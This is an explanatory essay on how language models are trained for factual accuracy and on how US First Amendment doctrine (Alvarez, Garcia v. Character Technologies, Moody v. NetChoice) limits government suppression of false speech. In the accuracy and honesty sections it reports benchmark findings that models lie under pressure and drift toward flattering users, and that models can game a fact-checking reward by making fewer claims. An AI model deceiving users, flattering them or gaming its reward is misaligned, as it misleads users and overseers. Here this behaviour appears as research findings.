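# Training AI models for factual accuracy and the First Amendment's limits on suppressing false speech

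## How models are trained to be accurate, and the legal question this raises

AI developers use factuality training to make a language model's statements accurate more often, or to make the model decline to answer when it is unsure. Companies do this because customers want correct answers. Governments in the United States also want accurate models, and they can influence developers by buying AI systems, funding research on them, suing companies over misleading claims and writing rules about what a chatbot may output. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech, limits how far officials can go. It has no general exception for false statements, and the Supreme Court declined to create one in United States v. Alvarez (2012). Recent orders and settlements also forbid officials to suppress speech by calling it misinformation.

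At some point, government encouragement of accuracy becomes truth-based suppression, which is government action that removes, blocks or discourages expression because officials judge it false. Identifying that point requires some understanding of how models are trained to be accurate, because someone has to decide what counts as true at every stage of training.

### From predicting text to answering questions

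A language model first learns to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous collection of documents through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until it assigns high probability to the words that come next. This objective doesn't measure whether the text is true. *Innovation* (2026) sets out the standard theoretical framework for hallucination, the field's word for confident, plausible falsehoods. The framework reflects the training objective by defining a fact as any statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, and a model that repeats a wrong date from Wikipedia counts as correct.

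Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining produces errors even when every training document is true. They compare producing a valid answer with judging whether a proposed answer is valid. Producing is at least as hard as judging, and a pretrained model's error rate when producing answers is roughly at least double its error rate when judging them. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would help a model judge which answer is right, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears often, so models rarely get it wrong. Real training data also contain myths and mistakes, which raise the error rate.

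Post-training, the second stage, turns the predictor into a model that answers questions. The developer trains the model on sample conversations, then collects judgments about which of two answers is better and trains it to produce answers like the preferred ones. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when people make the judgments, but another AI model can also make them. Kalai and colleagues note that such methods have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

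*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, concludes that accuracy is a performance target that exists only because developers build toward it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression online, go further and call accuracy an incoherent concept for a language model's behaviour as a whole. Both were criticising a proposal by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, so both had reason to stress human choice. The mathematics supports the law firm's claim, because a model trained only to predict text favours what its training documents contain, true or not. The advocacy groups' claim needs qualifying, since they accept that individual statements can be right or wrong, and a tester can count the errors across many questions.

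### Where accuracy enters

A developer can first influence a model's accuracy when choosing its training data, by dropping unreliable websites and giving reference works and journals more weight. The developer decides which publishers to trust and relies on their authors and editors to judge whether individual claims are true.

Fine-tuning on ranked answers is a more fine-grained method. The model drafts several answers to a question, a rater ranks them by how well the evidence supports them, and training makes the best one more likely. The rater decides what is true, following the developer's instructions. But raters also have preferences, and ZwillGen points out that models drift toward telling users what they want to hear because users prefer validation. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them.

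Human rating is slow, so developers can use an automated fact-checker instead. It splits a long answer into separate claims, looks each one up in a reference collection and gives a reward equal to the share of claims it finds support for. A biography with eight supported claims out of ten would earn 0.8. This gives whoever maintains the reference collection authority over what counts as accurate. The checker gives no credit for a true claim missing from the collection, and it rewards a false claim that matches an outdated entry. Because the reward depends on the share of claims supported, the model can also raise its score by making fewer, safer claims.

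Retrieval gives a model documents to read when it answers a question, usually through a search engine, without changing the model's training. This helps most with recent events. Much of the answer then depends on how the search engine ranks its results and on the content of those sites, and the model may still guess when the search finds nothing useful.

The last method is the system prompt, written instructions that the developer, or a business using the developer's model, places before every conversation. Whoever writes the prompt decides what it requires, which might include citing sources or describing both sides of a scientific dispute. Changing it takes minutes and requires no retraining, so an outside complaint could take effect faster through the system prompt than through any of the other methods.

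### Training a model to abstain

All of these methods are meant to make answers correct. A developer can also use a scoring rule to train the model to recognise when it should give no answer.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. A model that is 60% confident expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6 from guessing. Zero is better, so the model does best by abstaining. At 80% confidence the sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and answering pays. The break-even point is 75%. Kalai and colleagues give the general rule: to make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*, charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.)

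| Cost of a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Most tests of AI models have not penalized wrong answers, so a model can raise its expected score by guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that always guesses outranks an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain, and developers compete on these rankings. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the mainstream tests to penalize wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions.

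The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Pretrained models often meet that standard, but post-training can make their confidence less reliable.

Somebody has to choose the penalty for errors, because no fact about the world determines the right one. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies with the application and the users; a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong film title. ZwillGen treats the threshold as an ordinary engineering trade-off, since users want both answers and accuracy, and more of one often means less of the other.

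### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test, AA-Omniscience, that measures guessing directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how it works. An automated agent writes questions from authoritative publications in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and discards ambiguous ones. The model under test gets no search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if confident. A second AI model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct:

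incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, keeps that definition. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next models did worse, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

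These rates cover only the questions a model failed to get right. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions, when it could have abstained or given a partial answer, not that 59% of all its answers were false. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of all questions right and had a rate of 11% on the rest, so it gave wrong answers to under 5% of the whole test. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Together, these figures imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong.

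Opus gave more correct answers than Carbon but also several times as many false ones. Opus scores higher if false answers carry no penalty, but Carbon scores higher if the penalty for each one exceeds about 0.6 points. A law or contract that required "the most accurate model" would have to specify that penalty before anyone could identify the model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets its own balance, giving accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and the avoidance of guessing 5%.

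How often a model abstains can also change without a similar change in how much it knows. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of the fall came from the model guessing less.

### Accuracy and honesty

Honesty training, unlike accuracy training, aims to make a model say what it internally treats as true, whether or not that is correct. Many tests do not clearly distinguish honesty from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test designed to separate them.

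Each of Ren and colleagues' 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The researchers put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, which include half-written drafts that already contain falsehoods and requests to invent statistics. The researchers then ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's "belief". The model is accurate if this belief matches the facts, and honest if its statement under pressure matches the belief. A model that consistently gives 15% for the poverty rate, under pressure or not, is inaccurate but honest. One that gives 11.4% when asked neutrally and 5% in a press release is accurate but lying, as the benchmark defines it. The method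 requires only consistent answers, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that models believe things as people do.

Across 27 models, accuracy correlated strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall as computing power increased (−0.60). Among ten leading models, the share of examples on which the model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Those models date from early 2025 and developers have since replaced them, so the scores do not describe current models. The automated grading matched human labels only 86% of the time, and the measurement did not cover deception by omission.

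The distinction between accuracy and honesty still matters for law because testing accuracy requires someone to supply the correct answers. An examiner can test honesty by comparing two outputs of the same model, without an official having to rule on the underlying fact.

### Settled facts, disputed facts and opinions

An answer key is harmless enough for a question like the boiling point of water, because any competent rater, reference work or search engine will give the same answer, 100 °C at standard atmospheric pressure.

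US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 spread from an animal or from a laboratory, several of them with low confidence. A developer could defensibly train a model to name the likelier explanation, describe the disagreement or decline to answer. No scoring rule can pick between these choices, because there is no agreed answer to score against. If a developer, a rater or an official marks one answer as correct anyway, the model learns that party's side of the dispute.

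Questions of opinion have no single correct answer, so models can answer them differently without any of the answers being false. When ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century, ChatGPT listed Franklin Roosevelt, Einstein and Martin Luther King, while Claude and Gemini both replaced Einstein with Henry Ford.

The published tests ask almost entirely about settled facts, such as boiling points. Jackson and colleagues require every question to have a single correct answer, and Ren and colleagues leave out matters that are subjective or widely debated. A good score on either test is therefore little evidence of how a model handles contested questions, where governments are most likely to apply pressure over "misinformation".

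### The legal question in three steps

Whether government encouragement of accuracy has become unlawful suppression depends on whether the government acted, whether it burdened protected expression, and whether it did so because officials judged the expression false.

The First Amendment restricts only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government, so the first question is whether there is any. In Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019), the private nonprofit that ran New York's public-access television channels suspended two producers, who sued. They lost because the Free Speech Clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". An AI developer that decides on its own to train a model for accuracy, or to have the model reject a conspiracy theory, likewise raises no First Amendment issue. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the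 Amendment protects such choices as editorial judgment. That depends partly on whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech, the issue in Garcia v. Character Technologies. The company's decision can become state action if government compels it or makes it jointly with the company. An official's threat is itself state action, whatever the company does next.

The second question is whether the government is applying pressure or only participating. A ban, a fine, or a credible threat of either burdens expression, as does forcing a company to print a statement it would rather leave out. Publishing a free set of verified medical facts does not, because developers can ignore it. Burdens on users count as well as burdens on companies, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. Some expression, such as fraud, is not protected.

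The third question is why the government is imposing the rule. A limit on the electricity that data centres may use could reduce a model's output, but it would apply whether or not the output is true. A rule aimed at falsity is content-based, meaning that it depends on what somebody says. In Police Department of Chicago v. Mosley (1972), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on picketing near schools that made an exception for labour disputes. It said government may not restrict expression "because of its message, its ideas, its subject matter, or its content". Viewpoint-based rules also favour one side of a dispute. The leading example is Rosenberger v. University of Virginia (1995), in which a public university paid to print student publications but refused to pay for a Christian one.

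Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that any federal accuracy standard is content-based on its face because nobody can apply it without examining what the system said. That reasoning is too broad as a general test. In City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising (2022), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a rule is content-based whenever an official must read a sign to apply it. But the groups' conclusion is probably still right, because an accuracy rule depends on the substance of the message, while Austin's rule depended on where a billboard stood in relation to the business it advertised. The groups also argue that even an evenly applied accuracy standard discriminates by viewpoint. That claim is harder to accept for settled facts such as boiling points, but much stronger for disputed questions such as the origin of a virus, where the government would be enforcing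 one side's answer.

These labels matter because they determine how closely a court will examine the rule, which lawyers call the level of scrutiny.

| Test | Where it usually applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based rules | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral rules and, in a similar form, most limits on advertising | The rule advances an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary |
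| *Zauderer* standard | Compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure reasonably relates to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome |

Few laws survive strict scrutiny, and courts almost never uphold viewpoint-based restrictions on private speech. The *Zauderer* standard, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is far more lenient.

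Suppose a state health department thinks chatbots give poor advice about vaccines. If it publishes a set of questions with sourced answers and invites developers to train on them, the government has acted but burdened nobody. If it instead lists claims about vaccine side effects and fines any company whose chatbot repeats one, the answer to all three questions is yes, and strict scrutiny applies. The department could also require companies to publish their chatbots' error rates, and argue for the *Zauderer* standard because an error rate is a plain fact. The companies could reply that the rate depends on the choice of denominator, since Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the same test is about 17% or 50% depending on which is used.

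## United States v. Alvarez: when the state may punish a falsehood

United States v. Alvarez, the Supreme Court's main decision on false speech, arose from a 2007 meeting of a water district board in Claremont, California. Xavier Alvarez, a new member, introduced himself as a retired marine and said he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor, the highest US military award. He had never served in the military. Alvarez told other lies, including that he had played hockey for the Detroit Red Wings, but only the one about the medal was a crime. Under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, falsely claiming to have received a military decoration carried a sentence of up to six months in prison, or up to a year if the claim concerned the Medal of Honor.

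Alvarez pleaded guilty but reserved the right to argue that the Act violated the First Amendment. In June 2012 the Supreme Court agreed with him, six to three. The case was an unusually clean test of the legal status of falsehoods because Alvarez had deliberately lied about a checkable fact and apparently gained nothing by it. The government could not point to a fraud or a victim, so it had to argue that the falsehood alone justified punishment.

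The Justices in the majority disagreed about why Alvarez should win. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* reports that six Justices thought such lies deserved some constitutional protection but disagreed about how much, and three thought they deserved none.

### The three opinions

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote a plurality opinion for four Justices, one short of a majority. He began with the rule that government may restrict speech for its content only within a few long-established categories, such as incitement, defamation, fraud and true threats. False statements in general are not one of them. The government cited earlier decisions that had described falsehoods as valueless. Kennedy replied that those decisions all involved defamation, fraud or some other recognised harm, and that even there falsity might not be enough unless the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its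 truth. He added that the Court had never considered a law that "targets falsity and nothing more".

Kennedy also saw no limit to the power the government claimed. If Congress could punish this lie wherever anyone told it, even in a whisper, it could make a list of other subjects on which false statements were crimes. He compared that power to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

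Kennedy then applied "exacting scrutiny", in effect strict scrutiny. He accepted that the government had a compelling interest in protecting the medal's integrity, but found it had not shown that lies like Alvarez's damaged the medal or that counterspeech, meaning a public answer to the falsehood, would fail. Counterspeech had worked in Alvarez's case. The press reported his lie, people ridiculed him online and a fellow board member called for his resignation. The government objected that lost military records make some claims impossible to check, and Kennedy answered that prosecutors would have the same difficulty.

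Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, supplied the other two votes for Alvarez. He applied intermediate scrutiny, which he described as asking whether a law harms speech out of proportion to its benefits. He thought false statements about easily verifiable facts contribute less than true ones but can still comfort the sick, stop a panic or, as in Socrates' method of teaching, help a listener work out what is true. He worried more that honest people might stay silent for fear of making a mistake, and that prosecutors might prosecute selectively, charging a pacifist who falsely claimed to be a war hero while ignoring his opponents. The Act covered bar-room boasting as well as serious deception, and Breyer thought a narrower statute combined with a public register of awards would probably serve the same purpose.

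Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. He argued that a false statement of fact has no value of its own and deserves protection only when punishing it would also discourage true speech. The Stolen Valor Act did not discourage true speech, because it covered only knowing lies about the speaker's own record, and Alvarez's lawyer could not name any truthful speech it would deter. Alito also gave the best evidence of harm. More than 600 Virginia residents had falsely claimed the Medal of Honor in a single year, although the government had awarded it only 3,476 times since 1861. In one region, 12 men had used false claims to take over $1.4 million in veterans' benefits, but the government could prosecute that as ordinary fraud without the Act.

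On most subjects that concern AI developers, Alito was as protective of speech as the other justices. He wrote that it is "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" about history, the social sciences and other matters of public concern. He included matters on which scholars widely agree, because accepted wisdom sometimes proves mistaken.

### Which test a court would apply to an accuracy rule

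| Opinion | Votes | Lie about one's own medal | False claim about history or science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 4 | Strict scrutiny; the Act fails | Strict scrutiny, under the same general rule |
| Breyer | 2 | Intermediate scrutiny; the Act fails | Strict scrutiny in many contexts |
| Alito | 3 | No protection; the Act stands | Protected, because punishment would endanger true speech |

When no opinion has five votes, lower courts usually follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result, under Marks v. United States (1977). The First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh therefore treats Breyer's opinion as controlling for easily verifiable facts. For history, science and similar subjects, Volokh (2022), in *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?*, adds the two votes for Breyer's opinion to the three for Alito's and finds a majority for protecting even deliberate lies. He calls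 this protection "categorical", which goes slightly beyond what Breyer wrote, and the Court was not reviewing a law against lies on these subjects. But none of the nine Justices proposed a lenient test for such laws.

If a state fined developers for chatbot output that falsely credits someone with the Medal of Honor, it could cite Breyer's concurrence and ask for intermediate scrutiny. It could not do so if the fine were for giving the wrong origin of the COVID-19 virus. Even the medal rule would be harder to defend than the Stolen Valor Act. The Justices read the Act as punishing people who knowingly lied about themselves, while the medal rule would punish developers for a chatbot's unknowing mistakes about other people.

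Later decisions have moved towards Kennedy's stricter test. In Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015), a case about a town's sign rules, the Court said that content-based laws generally receive strict scrutiny. Techdirt's *The First Amendment Gives You The Right To Lie, Even With AI* (2024) reports that lower courts also applied strict scrutiny when they struck down bans on campaign lies in Ohio, Minnesota and Massachusetts. A state defending penalties for false chatbot answers should expect strict scrutiny, and Breyer's test is the best it can hope for.

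### The falsehoods that the state can punish

Many laws against lying survived Alvarez untouched. Breyer went through them to show how much more they require than a false statement.

| Falsehood | What the law typically requires besides falsity |
|---|---|
| Fraud | A knowing lie about something important, on which the victim relied and lost by it |
| Defamation | Harm to a person's reputation and some fault; for public officials, knowledge of falsity or recklessness |
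| Perjury | A knowing lie under oath that matters to the proceeding |
| Lying to federal officials | A knowing lie that matters to official business |
| Impersonating an official | A pretence of authority, often one that leads somebody to act differently |
| False commercial claims | A claim likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them |

These offences usually combine a specific statement, a culpable state of mind and a concrete harm, which need not be financial. Norton (2022), in *Distrust, Negative First Amendment Theory, and the Regulation of Lies*, observes that all nine Justices accepted laws against impersonating officials and lying to them. She argues that these lies all change what the listener does, to the liar's advantage. A fake police officer who talks a witness into giving up information does harm even if the witness loses no money.

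False commercial claims are the main exception to the state-of-mind requirement, since a company can break consumer-protection law without meaning to deceive anyone. Courts allow this because advertising has weaker First Amendment protection and a seller can easily check claims about its own product. A developer's advertisement for its model is therefore easier to regulate than the model's answers.

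Those answers do not fit the usual pattern well. A chatbot's reply is a specific statement, but the law recognises no intent in a machine. The test by Ren and colleagues detects when models under pressure contradict what they say when asked neutrally, which resembles lying. A court would still look for a person or company with a guilty state of mind, and nobody at the developer reads the answer before the user does. The developer knows that some answers will be false, just as a newspaper editor knows that the paper will print errors this year, but that general knowledge does not make the editor reckless about every article. A complaint about a particular answer could change what the developer knows, which matters most in defamation.

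The scale of chatbot use complicates the question of harm. If a chatbot answers a billion questions a day and gets 1% wrong, it gives ten million false answers daily. Most would be harmless, such as a wrong film title, but a few could lead somebody to take the wrong dose of a drug. A general prohibition on false answers would cover all ten million, while the established offences would let a court single out the dangerous ones if it also found the required fault.

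### How Congress repaired the Stolen Valor Act

Congress passed a replacement within a year. The *Stolen Valor Act of 2013* punishes anyone who fraudulently claims to hold certain decorations "with intent to obtain money, property, or other tangible benefit", with a maximum sentence of one year. The new Act covers fewer awards than the old one, and it requires the prosecutor to prove both that the speaker was deceitful and that they intended to profit by the deceit.

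Alvarez probably could not be convicted under the new law, since Kennedy found no sign that he had lied to get a job or a financial benefit. Alito had already objected to this kind of fix. He thought it odd to treat a dollar given to a beggar posing as a veteran as constitutionally more important than the damage to the medal.

A legislature could write an AI law with the same limits that saved the Stolen Valor Act, punishing only people who knowingly use a chatbot's false answers to obtain money. Such a law would stand a good chance in court, but it would do very little for accuracy because it would not cover most chatbot errors, which involve no deceit and no attempt to profit.

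### Why the law tolerates falsehoods

Volokh explains which lies are protected and which are punishable by who is best placed to correct them. Historians and scientists correct one another, and journalists and opposing politicians have good reason to expose false claims about government. Hardly anyone will investigate whether a private person took a bribe, so courts have to settle that in a libel suit. Officials are also poor judges of claims in which they have a stake. Under the Sedition Act of 1798, a court convicted the writer Thomas Cooper of publishing falsehoods, partly because he had described the late 1790s as a "time of peace". Cooper's phrase was at least arguable, since the country was then in an undeclared naval conflict with France, which President John Adams later called a "half War".

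Volokh adds that expert agreement is worth trusting only if people can dispute it without legal punishment. Most people know little about the killing of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire in 1915, but they have reason to accept historians' conclusion that it was genocide, because critics can challenge that conclusion and have not overturned it.

Chatbots weaken Volokh's point about correction. Alvarez lied at a public meeting, in front of people who could expose him, whereas a chatbot answers one person in private. Outsiders can put the same question to the model and publish the result, but by then many users may have relied on the answer. But chatbots strengthen his point about expert agreement. If a statute required them to give the official account of a disputed event, a user who got the same answer from three chatbots would learn only what the statute required.

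*Liar in a crowded theater*, by the cybersecurity law scholar Jeff Kosseff, offers a broader defence, with chapters on topics including uncertainty, opinion and the efficacy of regulation. Law & Liberty's review of the book, *Free Speech Beyond the Marketplace*, points out that most people know only the "marketplace of ideas" argument, which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes popularised in 1919: the best test of truth is whether an idea wins acceptance in open competition. According to CM Law Library Blog's *This Just In* (2024), Kosseff also thinks courts are unsuited to deciding what is true and would rather limit the harm that misinformation does than regulate speech.

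The marketplace argument is less convincing when a handful of companies supply most chatbot answers. The argument from uncertainty is stronger, because a legal list of correct answers goes out of date. A developer could then break the law by promptly updating its model after a scientific correction, before the list had changed.

The purpose of a false output also matters. Chen and Marceau argue in *High Value Lies, Ugly Truths, and First Amendment* that some lies deserve protection because they advance the goals of free speech, not merely because punishing them might deter honest speakers. Much of what people ask chatbots to write is harmlessly false, such as a short story about an impostor with a fake medal. An accuracy rule would need to exclude fiction, satire and role-play, and a regulator would often need the whole conversation to tell whether an output was meant as fact.

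### The case for regulating more of them

Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School thinks that current law tolerates too many falsehoods. In *Liars*, he accepts that free societies must allow most of them but would let governments regulate those that genuinely endanger health, safety or the public's capacity to govern itself. *A Framework for Regulating Falsehoods* (2022) proposes weighing the speaker's state of mind against the size, likelihood and timing of the harm. A companion piece, *Does the First Amendment Protect Falsehoods* (2022), puts each of these factors on a scale, with state of mind, for example, running from lying through recklessness and negligence to a reasonable mistake.

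Sunstein's framework suits a machine better than the established offences do, because low culpability need not end the inquiry. A developer that tested its model carefully has made, at worst, a reasonable mistake. But if the model tells someone about to take a drug the wrong dose, the harm may be grave, probable and immediate. A chatbot's errors are also more uniform than people's, since one model can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. Kalai and colleagues suggested that developers should ideally base the penalty for an error on the harm it does. Sunstein's framework would allow the state to do something similar.

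It is a proposal for changing the law, though, and Kennedy's opinion expressly rejected deciding which speech to protect by weighing its costs and benefits case by case. Critics also dispute the premise. A review of *Liars* in *Reason* doubts that the public believes more misinformation than it used to and suggests that prominent politicians may be driving much of the problem.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer had criticised the tradition behind Kennedy's confidence in counterspeech before Alvarez was decided. In *Facts and the First Amendment*, he points out that belief in astrology and denial of the Holocaust persist in countries where anyone may refute them. He argues that the classic writers on free speech, from John Milton onwards, were not concerned with plain factual error. Schauer does not conclude that widespread regulation of false speech would be wise or constitutional. His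 argument weakens the claim that truth will win by itself, but it does not rebut Kennedy's fear of official censors.

Norton argues that courts often protect worthless lies because they distrust government, and that they should check whether the distrust is justified in each setting. The warning signs are that officials have a stake in the answer, lack the competence to judge it, or have wide discretion under the rules. She also thinks courts should sometimes distrust powerful private speakers more than government, especially when listeners cannot protect themselves. Chatbot users often cannot, because they have no way to inspect the training data or see how confident the model was. A rule about clear arithmetic errors would raise few of Norton's warning signs about government, while a rule requiring chatbots to be "accurate" about public affairs would raise all of them.

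### Experts and official falsehoods

Courts do enforce standards of truth in professional practice, even when no one has lied. Robert Post, a constitutional scholar at Yale, discusses this in *Democracy, Expertise, and Academic Freedom* (2012). In public debate the law treats everyone's opinion as equal, but expert knowledge depends on disciplines that reject bad ideas. A dentist may publish a discredited theory about fillings, but if the dentist harms a patient by applying it, the patient can sue for malpractice, and the court will judge the treatment by the profession's standards.

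A chatbot's developer releases one model to the whole public, as a publisher releases a book, but each answer addresses a particular person's question, as a dentist's advice does. If courts treated the answer as professional advice, they could borrow a discipline's standards without asking officials to decide what is true. However, malpractice law depends on a relationship between a professional and a client, and a general-purpose chatbot has no licence and no profession.

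Using official statements as the standard would be worse, because governments lie too. Norton notes in *Can the Constitution stop the government from lying to the public* that official lies sometimes cause harm that only government can inflict. If the law measured a model's accuracy against agency statements, an agency's lie would count as correct, and developers would have to train their models not to contradict it. Such a law would also come close to punishing criticism of the state. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court held that government cannot use libel law to protect its own reputation, even against false allegations.

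### Preventing falsehoods before anyone hears them

Alvarez concerned punishment for words already spoken. Factuality training takes place before a user asks anything and makes false answers less likely. A legislature might argue that a compulsory training standard regulates the design of a product, as a crash standard does for cars, and does not punish speech.

If chatbot answers are protected speech, earlier decisions leave little room for the argument that an accuracy standard for training is like a car's crash standard. In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Supreme Court treated an order that stops publication in advance as more dangerous than punishment afterwards. In Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), it struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, although the tax did not refer to any message. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011),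 a case about violent video games, it said that the First Amendment applies equally to laws on creating speech and laws on distributing it. A crash standard also differs from an accuracy standard because an inspector can apply it without judging whether anybody's statement is true.

A compulsory accuracy standard would lack the safeguards that make punishment for fraud or perjury acceptable. During training, no user has received a false answer, nobody has tried to deceive anyone and no harm has occurred. The state would restrict a class of possible statements because officials expected them to be false.

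Even a penalty that applies only after a false answer restricts what AI models say in advance, because developers train their models to avoid it. Suppose fines make a wrong answer cost a developer nine times what a right answer earns. By the formula in Kalai and colleagues' paper, the model should then answer only when it is more than 90% confident. It would withhold every answer it was 80% sure of, and if its confidence was well calibrated, four out of five of those answers would have been true. Breyer feared that honest speakers would fall silent in this way, and although a model feels no fear, its users would still lose the true answers.

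Government can prevent falsehoods without restricting speech by supplying better information. Breyer recommended a public register of medals, and less than a month after the judgment the Department of Defense launched a website listing award recipients, which helps people expose impostors. A free government dataset of verified answers would likewise help AI developers without restricting anyone.

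## Garcia v. Character Technologies: whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

The objections to a compulsory accuracy standard rest on the assumption that a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, one of the first federal judges to consider whether they are, declined to assume so. The lawsuit was over a teenager's death rather than misinformation, but a government that wanted to control chatbots' answers would probably cite her ruling first.

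### The lawsuit and its early end

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals, and Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to the app, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. He died by suicide in February 2024 (ABA Journal, *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*).

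Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and licensed the technology. She alleged negligence, a defective product and deceptive business practices. A private lawsuit can raise a First Amendment issue because a court that awards damages uses government power.

Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment barred every claim. Courthouse News reports that the company relied on earlier cases in which families blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons and Dragons. The company also invoked its users' right to receive the chatbots' output. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors* explains that the company did so partly because Garcia wanted a court order changing how the chatbots worked.

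In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. She compared it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a ban on sales to young men. She added that the chatbot had no rights of its own, citing a 1983 decision that the company's lawyers had dismissed as a humorous footnote about a supposedly talking cat. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* covers that decision in more detail.

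But users have a right to receive the chatbots' output as speech only if it is speech. The company compared its chatbots to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects. Conway answered that the company had to explain how they were similar, and that it had not shown why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Speech has to express something, and she was not yet persuaded that a human expressive choice lay behind the output. She therefore wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the defence lawyers would have read "at this stage" as an invitation to try again later.

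Conway also let the product-liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not where they rested on "ideas or expressions within the app". Under her ruling, a false answer about history would therefore not be a product defect, even if the First Amendment did not protect it.

The free-speech group FIRE asked for an appeals court to step in quickly, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions about new technologies can become defaults for decades. Instead, the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Conway never returned to the speech question, and her order does not bind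 other judges.

### The developer as editor

Developers might claim First Amendment rights in a chatbot's answers as editors, and users might claim them as speakers or as listeners. Developers compare themselves to newspaper editors, who choose what to print without writing every word.

The Supreme Court considered how far that comparison extends to automated systems in Moody v. NetChoice (2024). NetChoice, a technology trade group, challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, but a majority explained that selecting and ranking other people's posts is expression. A state may not override those choices to produce what it considers a better balance of views. The platforms wanted to demote posts about phony medical treatments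 and false claims of election fraud, among others, so the choices the majority protected included private decisions about accuracy.

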